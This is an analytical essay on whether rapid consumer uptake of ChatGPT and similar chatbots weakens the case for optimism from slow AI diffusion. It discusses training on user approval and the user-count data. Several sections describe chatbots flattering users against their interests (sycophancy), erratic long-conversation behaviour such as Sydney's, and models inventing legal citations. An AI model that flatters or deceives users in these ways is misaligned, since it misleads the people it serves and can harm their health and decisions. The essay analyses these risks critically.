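# Fast consumer adoption of AI chatbots and the case for optimism from slow diffusion

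## The slow-diffusion argument and the challenge from consumer chatbots

The slow-diffusion thesis is the claim that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive, because people, organizations and institutions change slowly, however fast the technology improves. Some writers find this reassuring because societies should then have time to notice the harms and deal with them. The fast adoption of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, is in some tension with this thesis. Four years on, it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI and its competitors can also use these users' reactions to train the next version, and a chatbot that learns to win approval may learn to flatter.

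The thesis owes much of its popularity to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" without meaning to belittle it, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They were arguing against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, a highly autonomous system that exceeds human abilities and remakes the world in a few years. They argue that even if laboratory progress is very fast, AI will change society about as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They still hold this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does.

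### Four stages from the laboratory to society

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes four things that talk of "AI progress" tends to conflate. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods that extend what AI can do. An example is the large language model, the program behind a chatbot, which learns from huge quantities of text how to produce text. *Innovation* is the building of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, a team or a firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require firms to reorganize and norms and laws to change.

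Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (slides for a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay), uses software development as his example. Invention occurs when a research group trains a language model that can write working code. Innovation occurs when a company builds that model into a code editor, the program in which people write software, so that a user can type a request in plain English and get code back. Suppose the treasurer of an amateur choir, who has never programmed, uses the editor to make a small app that tracks who has paid this year's subscription. She has adopted the technology, after hearing of the editor, seeing that she could make an app, and learning to catch the editor's mistakes. Diffusion occurs if choices like hers multiply until people expect software to fit one person or household, an end state that Narayanan labels "extreme personalization". The treasurer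 may need an afternoon to make her app, but choirs, banks and courts would need much longer to settle who is responsible when a homemade program loses track of money.

The last two stages overlap, because diffusion in the essay is the process by which adoption rises. Narayanan's slides split diffusion into "early adoption" and "adaptation", while Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, lists three stages in all. The number of stages matters less than the fact that a person can start using a product long before the institutions around that person have adjusted to it.

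Researchers also need different measures at each stage. They can test methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, but products require uplift studies, which measure how much a tool improves people's work. Surveys show the extent of early adoption, and economic indicators track the later adjustment. The obstacles differ too. Researchers concentrate on the same popular ideas, a product that works in a demonstration may fail too often to be relied on, users have to learn what it is good for, and organizations, laws and norms change last. Electric power is the authors' preferred precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, dynamos did little for measured productivity. The gains came only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and ways of working around the production line.

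Arguments about speed often depend on another term, *deployment*, which means making a capability available to users in a product. A company that already runs a popular chatbot can do that almost instantly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "deployment is not diffusion". They add that judging diffusion requires knowing how many people use the capability, for how long and for what, as well as how many have access to it.

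### From slow diffusion to optimism

Slow-diffusion optimism is the inference that people draw from the thesis about safety. It has three steps.

1. Many of AI's harms grow with adoption. A model that stays in a laboratory can hurt few people; most of the damage becomes possible when companies deploy it and others come to depend on it.
2. The adoption that matters is slow. People may try a tool within days, but they take years to reorganize their work, their institutions and their important decisions around it.
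3. So there is time to adapt. People can see the early failures while few depend on the system, and can change the product, the rules or their own habits before many do.

The first two steps closely follow what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, and say that this chain offers "many points of leverage" to individuals, organizations and policymakers. They conclude that people need to worry less about how fast capabilities improve and should put effort into the deployment stage.

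The third step is only partly theirs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they do connect gradual progress to the chance for people and institutions to adapt. But their case for safety rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems from outside, for instance by auditing them, monitoring them and restricting what they may access. In the later guide, they say a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. They also don't assume that time alone will be enough. They ask governments to build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and to fund research on how people use AI and where it fails. An objection to slow-diffusion optimism therefore applies to only one part of their view.

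### How companies train a chatbot on what people like

The challenge from consumer chatbots depends on how companies make them. A company starts with a language model that has learned to predict how a text continues. The model is fluent but not especially helpful. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The company therefore trains it further on human preferences. Usually, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the company adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people choosing may be paid raters who follow written guidelines, or ordinary users, who give feedback explicitly by pressing a thumbs-up button and implicitly by coming back the next day.

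During training, the chatbot produces far more answers than people could ever read, so the company uses the human judgments it has collected to train a second model, the **reward model**, to predict such judgments. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score that estimates how much people would like the answer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The estimate can be wrong, and it also reflects the raters' tastes. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will tend to score the confident one higher, and training will make the chatbot more likely to give answers like it.

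User approval can also influence a chatbot later, when the company decides which version to release. In an **A/B test**, the company randomly assigns some users to the current version of a product and others to a new one, then compares what the two groups do, such as how often they press thumbs-up or how many return within a week. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the versions themselves. The test doesn't change either model, but it affects which one everyone else receives, so users' reactions can shape a chatbot even if the company never trains on their ratings.

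**Sycophancy** is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so sacrifices truth or their interests. For example, a man might describe his plan to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant and ask for an opinion. A sycophantic answer would praise his loyalty and nerve but leave out the risk of losing everything, giving up accuracy or his welfare to please him. An answer can be kind without being sycophantic, and it can also agree with him, since the plan may be a good one.

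"Misalignment" has several meanings in writing about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses it for AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody involved means harm. This happens because the objective the developers gave the system doesn't capture everything they wanted. Sycophancy fits this definition fairly well. A company wants helpful answers but trains for answers that people approve of, and the chatbot becomes better at winning approval than at helping. The fit is a little loose because a user who asks whether a plan is sound may be content with flattery at the time, even though it doesn't help him find out.

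After defining the word, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside "everyday" cases, such as toxic chatbot output, to consider whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The challenge from consumer chatbots concerns the everyday kind, repeated across a very large number of conversations, and does not require a chatbot that schemes or seeks power. In their later guide, they themselves list harmful effects of sycophancy among the social consequences of chatbots that surprised most observers. Their example is "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or deepen during long exchanges with a chatbot. They add that people had long expected chatbots to affect mental health in some way, but that this is different from predicting which effects would appear and how to avoid them.

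### The challenge in four steps

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not step in until it was too late. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of such speed in consequential tasks, but they named the adoption rate of new applications as a figure to keep watching. Someone could argue that consumer chatbots are such an example.

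1. The slow-diffusion thesis should cover consumer assistants. They are among the most widely used products of modern AI, and a general claim about how AI spreads ought to hold for them.
2. Consumer assistants spread fast. Each user can start alone, often free of charge, without waiting for an employer or a legislature.
3. Pressure from user feedback grows with the number of users. More users produce more ratings and more data on who returns, and they make a popular chatbot worth more to the company that owns it.
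4. So this pressure can outrun correction. Companies may push chatbots toward what pleases people faster than anyone can detect the resulting harm and put it right.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails. Perhaps the thesis was only ever about slower changes, such as those in how hospitals make decisions or how firms organize production. In that case the rapid spread of chatbots is not evidence against it, but the worry about user feedback remains, because it doesn't depend on which kind of diffusion the thesis was about.

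The claim that assistants spread fast could fail in a less obvious way. A weekly user count measures a product's *reach*, the number of people who use it in a given period. It doesn't measure *depth of use*, which is how often and how long people use the product, what they use it for, and how much they rely on it. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe on Sundays and someone who talks through a failing marriage every night each add one to the total. If most users resemble the first, then reach has grown quickly but the kind of adoption that worries people has not.

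The claim about feedback is ambiguous because "pressure" can mean three different things. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a company's training and release decisions push a model toward what users approve of or return to. *Exposure* is the number of people who use the model. *Commercial incentive* is what the company gains from a given rise in approval or retention. A larger audience raises exposure by definition. Whether it also raises the other two depends on how companies train their models and make money, and a company could in principle apply strong or weak optimization pressure whatever the size of its audience. If only exposure grows, each flaw in a chatbot reaches more people but does not become more severe.

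Even if optimization pressure rises with the number of users, the conclusion holds only if training causes damage faster than companies, researchers, regulators and users find and repair it. A company that can send a new model to everyone in a day can also withdraw one in a day, if somebody has noticed the problem and the company is willing to act.

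## Which uses of AI the slow-diffusion thesis covers

The challenge assumes that a general claim about how AI spreads should hold for consumer assistants. That depends on the evidence behind the claim, and nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns organizations such as hospitals, courts and factories. They say less about individuals, and what they do say supports slow-diffusion optimism less strongly.

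### Evidence from courts, hospitals and factories

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw first on their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict what a person will do, or what will happen to them, and making a decision about them based on that prediction. For example, a court may use it to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a child-protection agency to predict whether a parent will mistreat a child. The paper lists about 50 such applications, most of which use decades-old statistical methods. The usual model is a regression, a formula that adds up a few weighted facts about a person, such as age and previous arrests. More complex machine-learning methods are rare, and none of the applications use transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

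The two authors conclude that in these areas diffusion lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave in every situation. Their example is a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input helped the tool identify cases in old records, where a physician had already recognized the illness, but it was missing when the tool had to warn physicians before they noticed.

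Hospitals were using the tool before its weakness became known, which makes this example less reassuring. But hospitals find out afterwards which patients had sepsis, so someone could count the cases the tool missed. Nobody keeps a similar count of what people do after a chatbot tells them a symptom is probably harmless.

Productivity gains from electric power took 40 years to arrive partly because factories had to change how they were organized. Besides redesigning their buildings, owners had to give workers more autonomy and hire and train people differently, and they could learn how to do that only by experiment. People can use a chatbot at home without this kind of reorganization.

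In *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, Steve Newman lists the ways safety can slow adoption on their account: existing law, new regulation, consumer preference, and companies' fear of liability and backlash. Most of these act on organizations. Consumer preference acts on individuals, but it protects them only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Fear of liability and backlash may make a chatbot company more careful about what it releases, but it doesn't delay users once the product is out.

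The authors also rely on organizations in explaining what would stop a badly behaved AI system. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and they call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology." Individuals don't necessarily adopt a chatbot this way. A woman who asks for a soup recipe on Sunday can ask the same chatbot about her chest pain on Monday. The company may have tested its model on medical questions before release, but she doesn't need anyone's approval to start asking them.

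### What the authors say about individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the thesis to individuals too. In the same essay they argue that even when a company releases a new AI product online for free, people need time to change their workflows and habits. In their later guide, they say diffusion is limited by how fast individual users learn and, separately, by structural and legal changes that require collective action. They expect users' behaviour to change slowly but predictably, and are much less sure how quickly institutions can reform.

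This is a plausible account of why the benefits of a free chatbot arrive slowly, but it supports optimism about safety less well. The authors include learning to avoid the product's risks among the things that take time. Suppose a man starts asking a chatbot about his elderly mother's pills. It may be months before he catches it giving a wrong dose and begins to check its answers against the leaflet. In a hospital, slow adoption means that few patients depend on a tool while its faults are still being discovered. The son depends on the chatbot from the start and becomes cautious only slowly.

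The guide compares AI with the early internet to explain why AI adoption feels faster than it is, but the comparison also strengthens this point. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that computers were expensive in the 1990s, so many people first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. When they did buy a connection, it was slow and there was not much to see. They learned to use the internet safely as their use of it grew. Companies now deploy new AI capabilities instantly, Narayanan and Kapoor write, so users no longer have the buffer that gradual deployment once gave them. If that buffer also gave people time to learn about the dangers, its loss matters for safety however long the rest of diffusion takes.

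The original essay measures how intensively Americans use generative AI by its share of working hours. That is reasonable for an argument about productivity, but it leaves out personal uses, such as a conversation about a divorce.

### Whether personal questions are "consequential tasks"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for "consequential tasks", even where there was no regulation. They suggested that the slow back-and-forth between building a product and learning from its use might explain this. They promised to keep watching adoption rates, but those rates can test the claim only if it is clear which tasks count as consequential.

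The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does not strictly define which uses of AI the slow-diffusion thesis covers. Some passages refer to applications in which errors have serious consequences. Others refer to decisions that institutions make about people, such as those in its list of 50. Both descriptions cover a court's assessment of a defendant, but only the first can cover a person asking a chatbot for advice, because no institution is making a decision about that person.

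A hospital that wants to use an AI diagnostic tool has to validate it, train staff to use it and work out who is liable when it is wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration may also have to clear it as a medical device. A patient with the same symptoms can describe them to a chatbot and get an answer in seconds. If the chatbot answers "heartburn" and the patient is having a heart attack, the mistake can do as much harm as the same mistake by a hospital. The patient's question is therefore a consequential use of AI if "consequential" refers to the harm an error can do, but not if it covers only decisions that an institution makes about somebody, since the patient is the one deciding whether to go to bed or call an ambulance.

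The authors seem to place chatbots among the less serious uses. They discuss "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. They also mention a Google image generator that its makers had apparently never tested on historical figures, and remark that "Fortunately, these were not highly consequential applications." That judgment about products is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because people bring both trivial and grave questions to the same product. The Sydney case also suggests that developers can fail to foresee even how long people will talk to a chatbot, let alone what they will talk about.

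Health questions range from what a word in a blood-test report means to whether to stop taking a heart drug. A company's count of health questions would therefore be a poor measure of how many people rely on its chatbot for medical decisions. Researchers would need to know how many people acted on an answer without consulting anyone else, how often the answer was wrong, and what people would have done without the chatbot. Someone with chest pain could already have searched the web or called a sister, and either might have been worse than asking a chatbot.

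Emotional support fits the idea of a task less well, because a person may end up better or worse off through a long series of conversations rather than a single decision or error. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helens's critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, points to suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old. These cases show that the stakes can be very high, but they don't show how often conversations become this serious or what part the chatbot played in a death.

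Relationship advice is perhaps the most awkward case for a definition based on regulated decisions, which would exclude it. Leaving a spouse or breaking with a parent is among the most consequential things a person does, and it may be hard to undo. But regulators have never asked friends or advice columnists to validate their advice, and there is often no correct answer to validate it against.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that diffusion will stay slow in "high-consequence tasks" is therefore well supported for decisions that institutions make. Their evidence gives little reason to expect the same delay for decisions that people make alone after asking a chatbot. This doesn't show that large numbers of people have already handed such decisions over, since people can start asking chatbots quickly but come to rely on the answers slowly. Only rapid reliance would contradict the prediction.

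### Doctors, patients and the missing gatekeeper

This difference matters in the dispute over how quickly doctors are adopting AI. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they were using AI, and some commentators took this as a sign of rapid adoption in a field where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the figure includes routine uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use reasonable, because an unreliable tool can still be good at catching errors. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from leaving decisions to ChatGPT.

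This is a good answer about doctors, but very little of it applies to patients. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has already formed their own, based on years of training, and can reject a suggestion that makes no sense. A patient may have nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. A careless doctor can also lose their licence or face a malpractice suit, while a patient who is careless with their own health faces neither risk.

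Scott Alexander makes the broader case that individuals bypass institutions in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay from 2025. Alexander is a doctor who worked on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire experts to connect it to its systems and send its doctors for training. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether it has missed anything, often without any decision by the hospital. Alexander says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He accepts that courts and hospitals may go on using old statistics for formal predictions, but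 he considers this weak evidence of slow adoption, because the newer technology reached their staff by another route.

His numbers are harder to assess. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but doesn't describe who took part or what the researchers asked. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent in the medical association's survey unless "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. For patients he has only anecdotes, mainly Reddit users who tell one another to skip the doctor, and a popular post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor". These show that some people talk this way and others approve, but not how many have stayed away from a clinic.

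Most of Alexander's other examples are also professionals, who work under some supervision even when they use a chatbot secretly. He mentions lawyers who had to admit that their AI had made up the cases they cited. They were caught because court filings have readers with a reason to check them. In his group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so patients are something of an aside for him. But they are still the clearest example of his point, because a person using a phone at home doesn't have to bypass any institution.

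In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Helens argues that AI has more in common with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years, than with the personal computer, one of the comparisons Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. She also writes that slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted." This seems right for consumer assistants, since patients may take up chatbots quickly even if their hospital is slow to adopt AI. It is a weaker objection to the thesis as a whole, because Narayanan and Kapoor want to know when AI will change the economy, and institutions bring about much of that change. Helens allows that they may be "completely right about diffusion", but she objects to the word "normal".

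Narayanan and Kapoor have not yet answered these critics at length. In September 2025 they said that Alexander's remarks on the speed of diffusion talked past them, and that they were working on an in-depth analysis. A year later, *At a glance*, the selection of their main essays that they maintain for readers, included none devoted to the subject. The essays that apply their framework cover industries, occupations and institutions, including software engineering and legal services. In a July lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The spread of a consumer product would presumably not count as such a discontinuity.

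### The social-media precedent and the case for control

Narayanan and Kapoor make two points that limit how far the challenge counts against them. The first is in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They think the market for self-driving cars has mostly rewarded safety. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the field, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where companies arguably gave safety too little weight in designing the algorithms that choose what people see. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms, market forces arguably failed to align revenue with the good of society, and regulators were slow to act.

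They give two reasons for the difference. First, when a car crashes, it is fairly easy to establish whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harms from social media are extremely hard to attribute to the product, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Second, transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. Consumer chatbots look more like social media on both counts. A man who leaves a secure job after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot may never know whether he would have left anyway. However, the chatbot leaves a written record, which may make an individual case easier to investigate than the influence of a social media feed.

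The authors expected some AI products to follow the same course as social media, so showing that chatbots have done so does not by itself refute them. But this concession doesn't help slow-diffusion optimism either, because it means a technology can be normal in every sense they intend and still do harm that markets and governments fail to correct for years.

The other limit is that their case for safety rests mainly on controlling AI systems from outside, not on slow diffusion. They separate their economic and safety arguments again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, while their view of deliberate misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and on how resilient society is. They note that an attacker can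 do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI.

Someone who wants advice doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend the remark to ordinary users, but the same reasoning applies, because the slowness of organizations protects nobody when people can use AI without them. The safety of consumer assistants therefore depends on controlling the systems. Of the control methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, restricting access is useful when the danger lies in what the system itself might do, such as deleting files or moving money. A chatbot needs no special access to tell a lonely teenager what she wants to hear, and any harm comes from what she then believes and does. Auditing and monitoring are more promising, because a company can examine conversations for signs of flattery or dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor also count on market forces,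 arguing that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, but this is less convincing when the customer enjoys the error.

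## How quickly people took up AI assistants and how much they use them

The second step in the challenge is the claim that consumer assistants spread fast. Judging by the number of users, this is hard to dispute. There is less evidence about how much those users rely on chatbots, partly because OpenAI announces its user numbers every few months but publishes much less about what each user does.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion weekly users

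ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its release. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, lists the weekly figures OpenAI has disclosed since then, and the table uses that list through August 2026. The September figure comes from *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give matching figures for November 2023 and July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Most of them worked at OpenAI and could use its internal records.

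| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Who stated the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | OpenAI; also Chatterji and colleagues |
| August 2024 | 200 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| October 2024 | 250 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| December 2024 | 300 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| February 2025 | 400 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
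| July 2025 | about 700 million | OpenAI; also Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 800 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI, reported by ПРАЙМ |
| 2 December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | OpenAI at a press briefing, reported by Mediasat |

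Every figure in the table comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. An estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, offers some outside support. It found that the ChatGPT app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to WAM's *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users* (Shah, 2026) points out that the estimate leaves out people who use the website. The estimate also includes people who open the app only once a month. The first difference lowers the estimate relative to OpenAI's count and the second raises it, so the estimate is roughly consistent with that count but can't confirm it.

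ChatGPT's weekly user count rose eightfold from November 2023 to October 2025, doubling about every 8 months. It rose by half from October 2025 to the end of September 2026, and at that rate it would take about 20 months to double. The number of users added each month didn't fall, averaging about 30 million in the first period and about 34 million in the second. The percentage growth rate had to fall at some point because the number of adults is limited. Chatterji and colleagues put 700 million users at around 10 percent of the world's adults, which would make the September 2026 count of 1.2 billion about 17 percent and leave room for only two more doublings.

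Even so, OpenAI had planned for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to internal data described in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). In late July 2026, seven months after that deadline, the technology news site The Information reported that ChatGPT was only then close to that number. Herald Business attributes the delay to stronger competition from Google and Anthropic. The missed target shows that OpenAI's managers had high expectations, not that growth to about a billion users in under four years was slow.

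OpenAI's next figures are harder to explain. On 31 July, the company announced in *Building abundant intelligence* that its models had "more than one billion active users", without saying whether that meant weekly or monthly. The count covered all of OpenAI's platforms, including its programming tool Codex, according to Business Novinite's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*. Two months later, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been gaining about 20 million weekly users a month between February and July, so a gain of 200 million in two months would be five times as fast.

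The surge may be real, or OpenAI may have changed which products or visits it counts. It is impossible to tell without a published definition. The estimate of recent growth depends heavily on this jump. If the series stopped at one billion at the end of July, the doubling time since October 2025 would be about 30 months rather than 20.

Even a consistent weekly count could count the same person more than once. Chatterji and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenAI counts accounts, so a person with two email addresses can appear twice. Since April 2024 people have also been able to use ChatGPT without an account, and OpenAI identifies these visitors by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. A visitor who clears her cookies or switches from her laptop to her phone is counted as a second user. The 100 million users in November 2023 were all logged in, but the later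 totals include visitors without accounts, so the table somewhat exaggerates growth.

Daily user counts give a better idea of habit than weekly ones. ChatGPT had about 160 million daily users in March 2025, a figure cited in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review of adoption data by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. OpenAI was then reporting 400 to 500 million weekly users, so on a typical day well over half of that week's users did not open ChatGPT. Evans asks in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* why the ratio of daily to weekly users is so poor if chatbots are going to transform people's lives.

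ChatGPT's two largest rivals report monthly users. Google announced a billion for its Gemini app in its summary of August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in the autumn of 2025, according to TVN24, which warns that neither figure is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one. The three figures also can't be added together, because many people use more than one assistant.

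Meta's figure of a billion users needs particular caution because the company has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) says it is hard to know how many of those people chose to use the assistant and how many opened it once by accident. In Epoch's own poll of registered voters in the United States, about 35 percent had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24 percent had used Gemini, while Meta AI lagged far behind both. The paper adds that Meta is strongest in other countries, so an American poll can't settle the matter.

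### The chart of the first two months

The best-known evidence of fast adoption is a chart of how long various products took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, while products such as Instagram and Netflix took years. The chart's figure for ChatGPT comes from an estimate of monthly users for January 2023 by the bank UBS, as IT之家 notes. The 100 million in the table refers to weekly users, a level ChatGPT reached ten months later.

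Narayanan and Kapoor think this may be the most misleading statistic in the debate. They argue that the chart compares ChatGPT with products that had reasons to start slowly. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until one's friends have joined, and products with such network effects nearly always start slowly. Spotify was open only to invited users at first, and Netflix launched as a paid subscription with a limited catalogue. ChatGPT, by contrast, was useful from its first day, regardless of how many other people used it. They also think the chart captures curiosity, since there was "deafening buzz" around ChatGPT and many people will try an app that everyone is talking about.

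Other apps have grown as fast and then faded. The authors mention Pokémon Go and Threads, Meta's competitor to Twitter, which could draw on Instagram's existing users and which they call "something of a dud". AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* also concludes that ChatGPT probably didn't set a record, though its author still considers the growth an outlier. Threads is the most useful of these objections, because it grew as quickly as ChatGPT and people still largely lost interest.

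The paper's next point has held up less well. It says that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users a year later, so growth must have slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. This is a fair description of 2023. Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages as that year went on, as one would expect if the novelty was wearing off.

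But ChatGPT then grew from 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, doubling every seven months. Most of this growth had already happened when Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide in September 2025. They criticize the chart for leaving out the slowdown after the first two months, but don't mention the much larger growth that followed. Curiosity about a new product is a poor explanation for growth that began nearly two years after launch. It is an even poorer explanation for why the earliest users began sending more messages again in late 2024 and, by mid-2025, were sending more than ever before.

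The paper's main objection still holds. It argues that two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion to begin, such as users rearranging how they work, so the chart contains no evidence about whether the usual barriers have weakened. Even a count taken after four years can show only that people keep using a product, not what has changed in their lives or workplaces.

It is fairer to compare adoption over several years and across a whole population. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* examines how long American households took to adopt a range of technologies. Electricity took around 40 years to reach 70 percent of households and the telephone about 60, but later technologies spread faster. If that trend had continued, a technology launched in 2022 would have taken about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and about 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. The paper estimates that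 10 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30 percent about six months later.

The researchers admit that this compares individuals with households, and that they had to estimate the number of American users from the country's share of visits to the website. Evans adds that ChatGPT had an easier start because it is a website. Nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for a telephone company to install broadband. That explains much of the speed, but the reason for the speed makes little difference to the question of how many people a flawed chatbot could reach, and how soon.

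### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion is a stronger reply than their critique of the chart. Three sets of figures support the distinction, some better than others.

The first concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, both enthusiastic users of AI, called this "pretty depressing".

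The use of thinking models may not be a good measure of how slowly people learn. About 95 percent of users had no paid subscription in April 2025, and Epoch AI notes that companies usually either withheld their best models from these users or strictly limited their use. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chooses between models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this raised the use of thinking models "dramatically". The increase came from the company making the choice for users, not from users suddenly learning.

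The figures on working hours are better evidence. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports on surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, the largest of which had about 5,000 respondents. As of late 2024, 45 percent of this age group used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 27 percent had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent had done so every workday. An earlier version of the study, summarized by The Decoder, estimated that AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours.

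The economists have repeated the survey every quarter, and the numbers have risen steadily. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2 to 39.2 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same time, the share of working hours in which AI assisted grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours people said it saved them grew from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. The 4.1 percent figure is above the top of the earlier range for the same year, so the economists presumably changed their method, and it would be wrong to treat the move from 3.5 to 6.3 percent as growth. The time savings are also people's own guesses, which may be wrong.

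Levels of use differ somewhat between surveys. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that in a February 2026 Gallup survey of more than 23,000 American employees, half said they used AI at work in some form, but only 28 percent said they used it daily or weekly. In both surveys, occasional use is much more common than frequent use.

Bick and his colleagues have since examined which tasks people use AI for in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped them with. They describe the result as "widespread but shallow." At least one worker in five uses AI in more than 80 percent of occupations. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers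 who perform them, and no task is done with AI by more than 70 percent.

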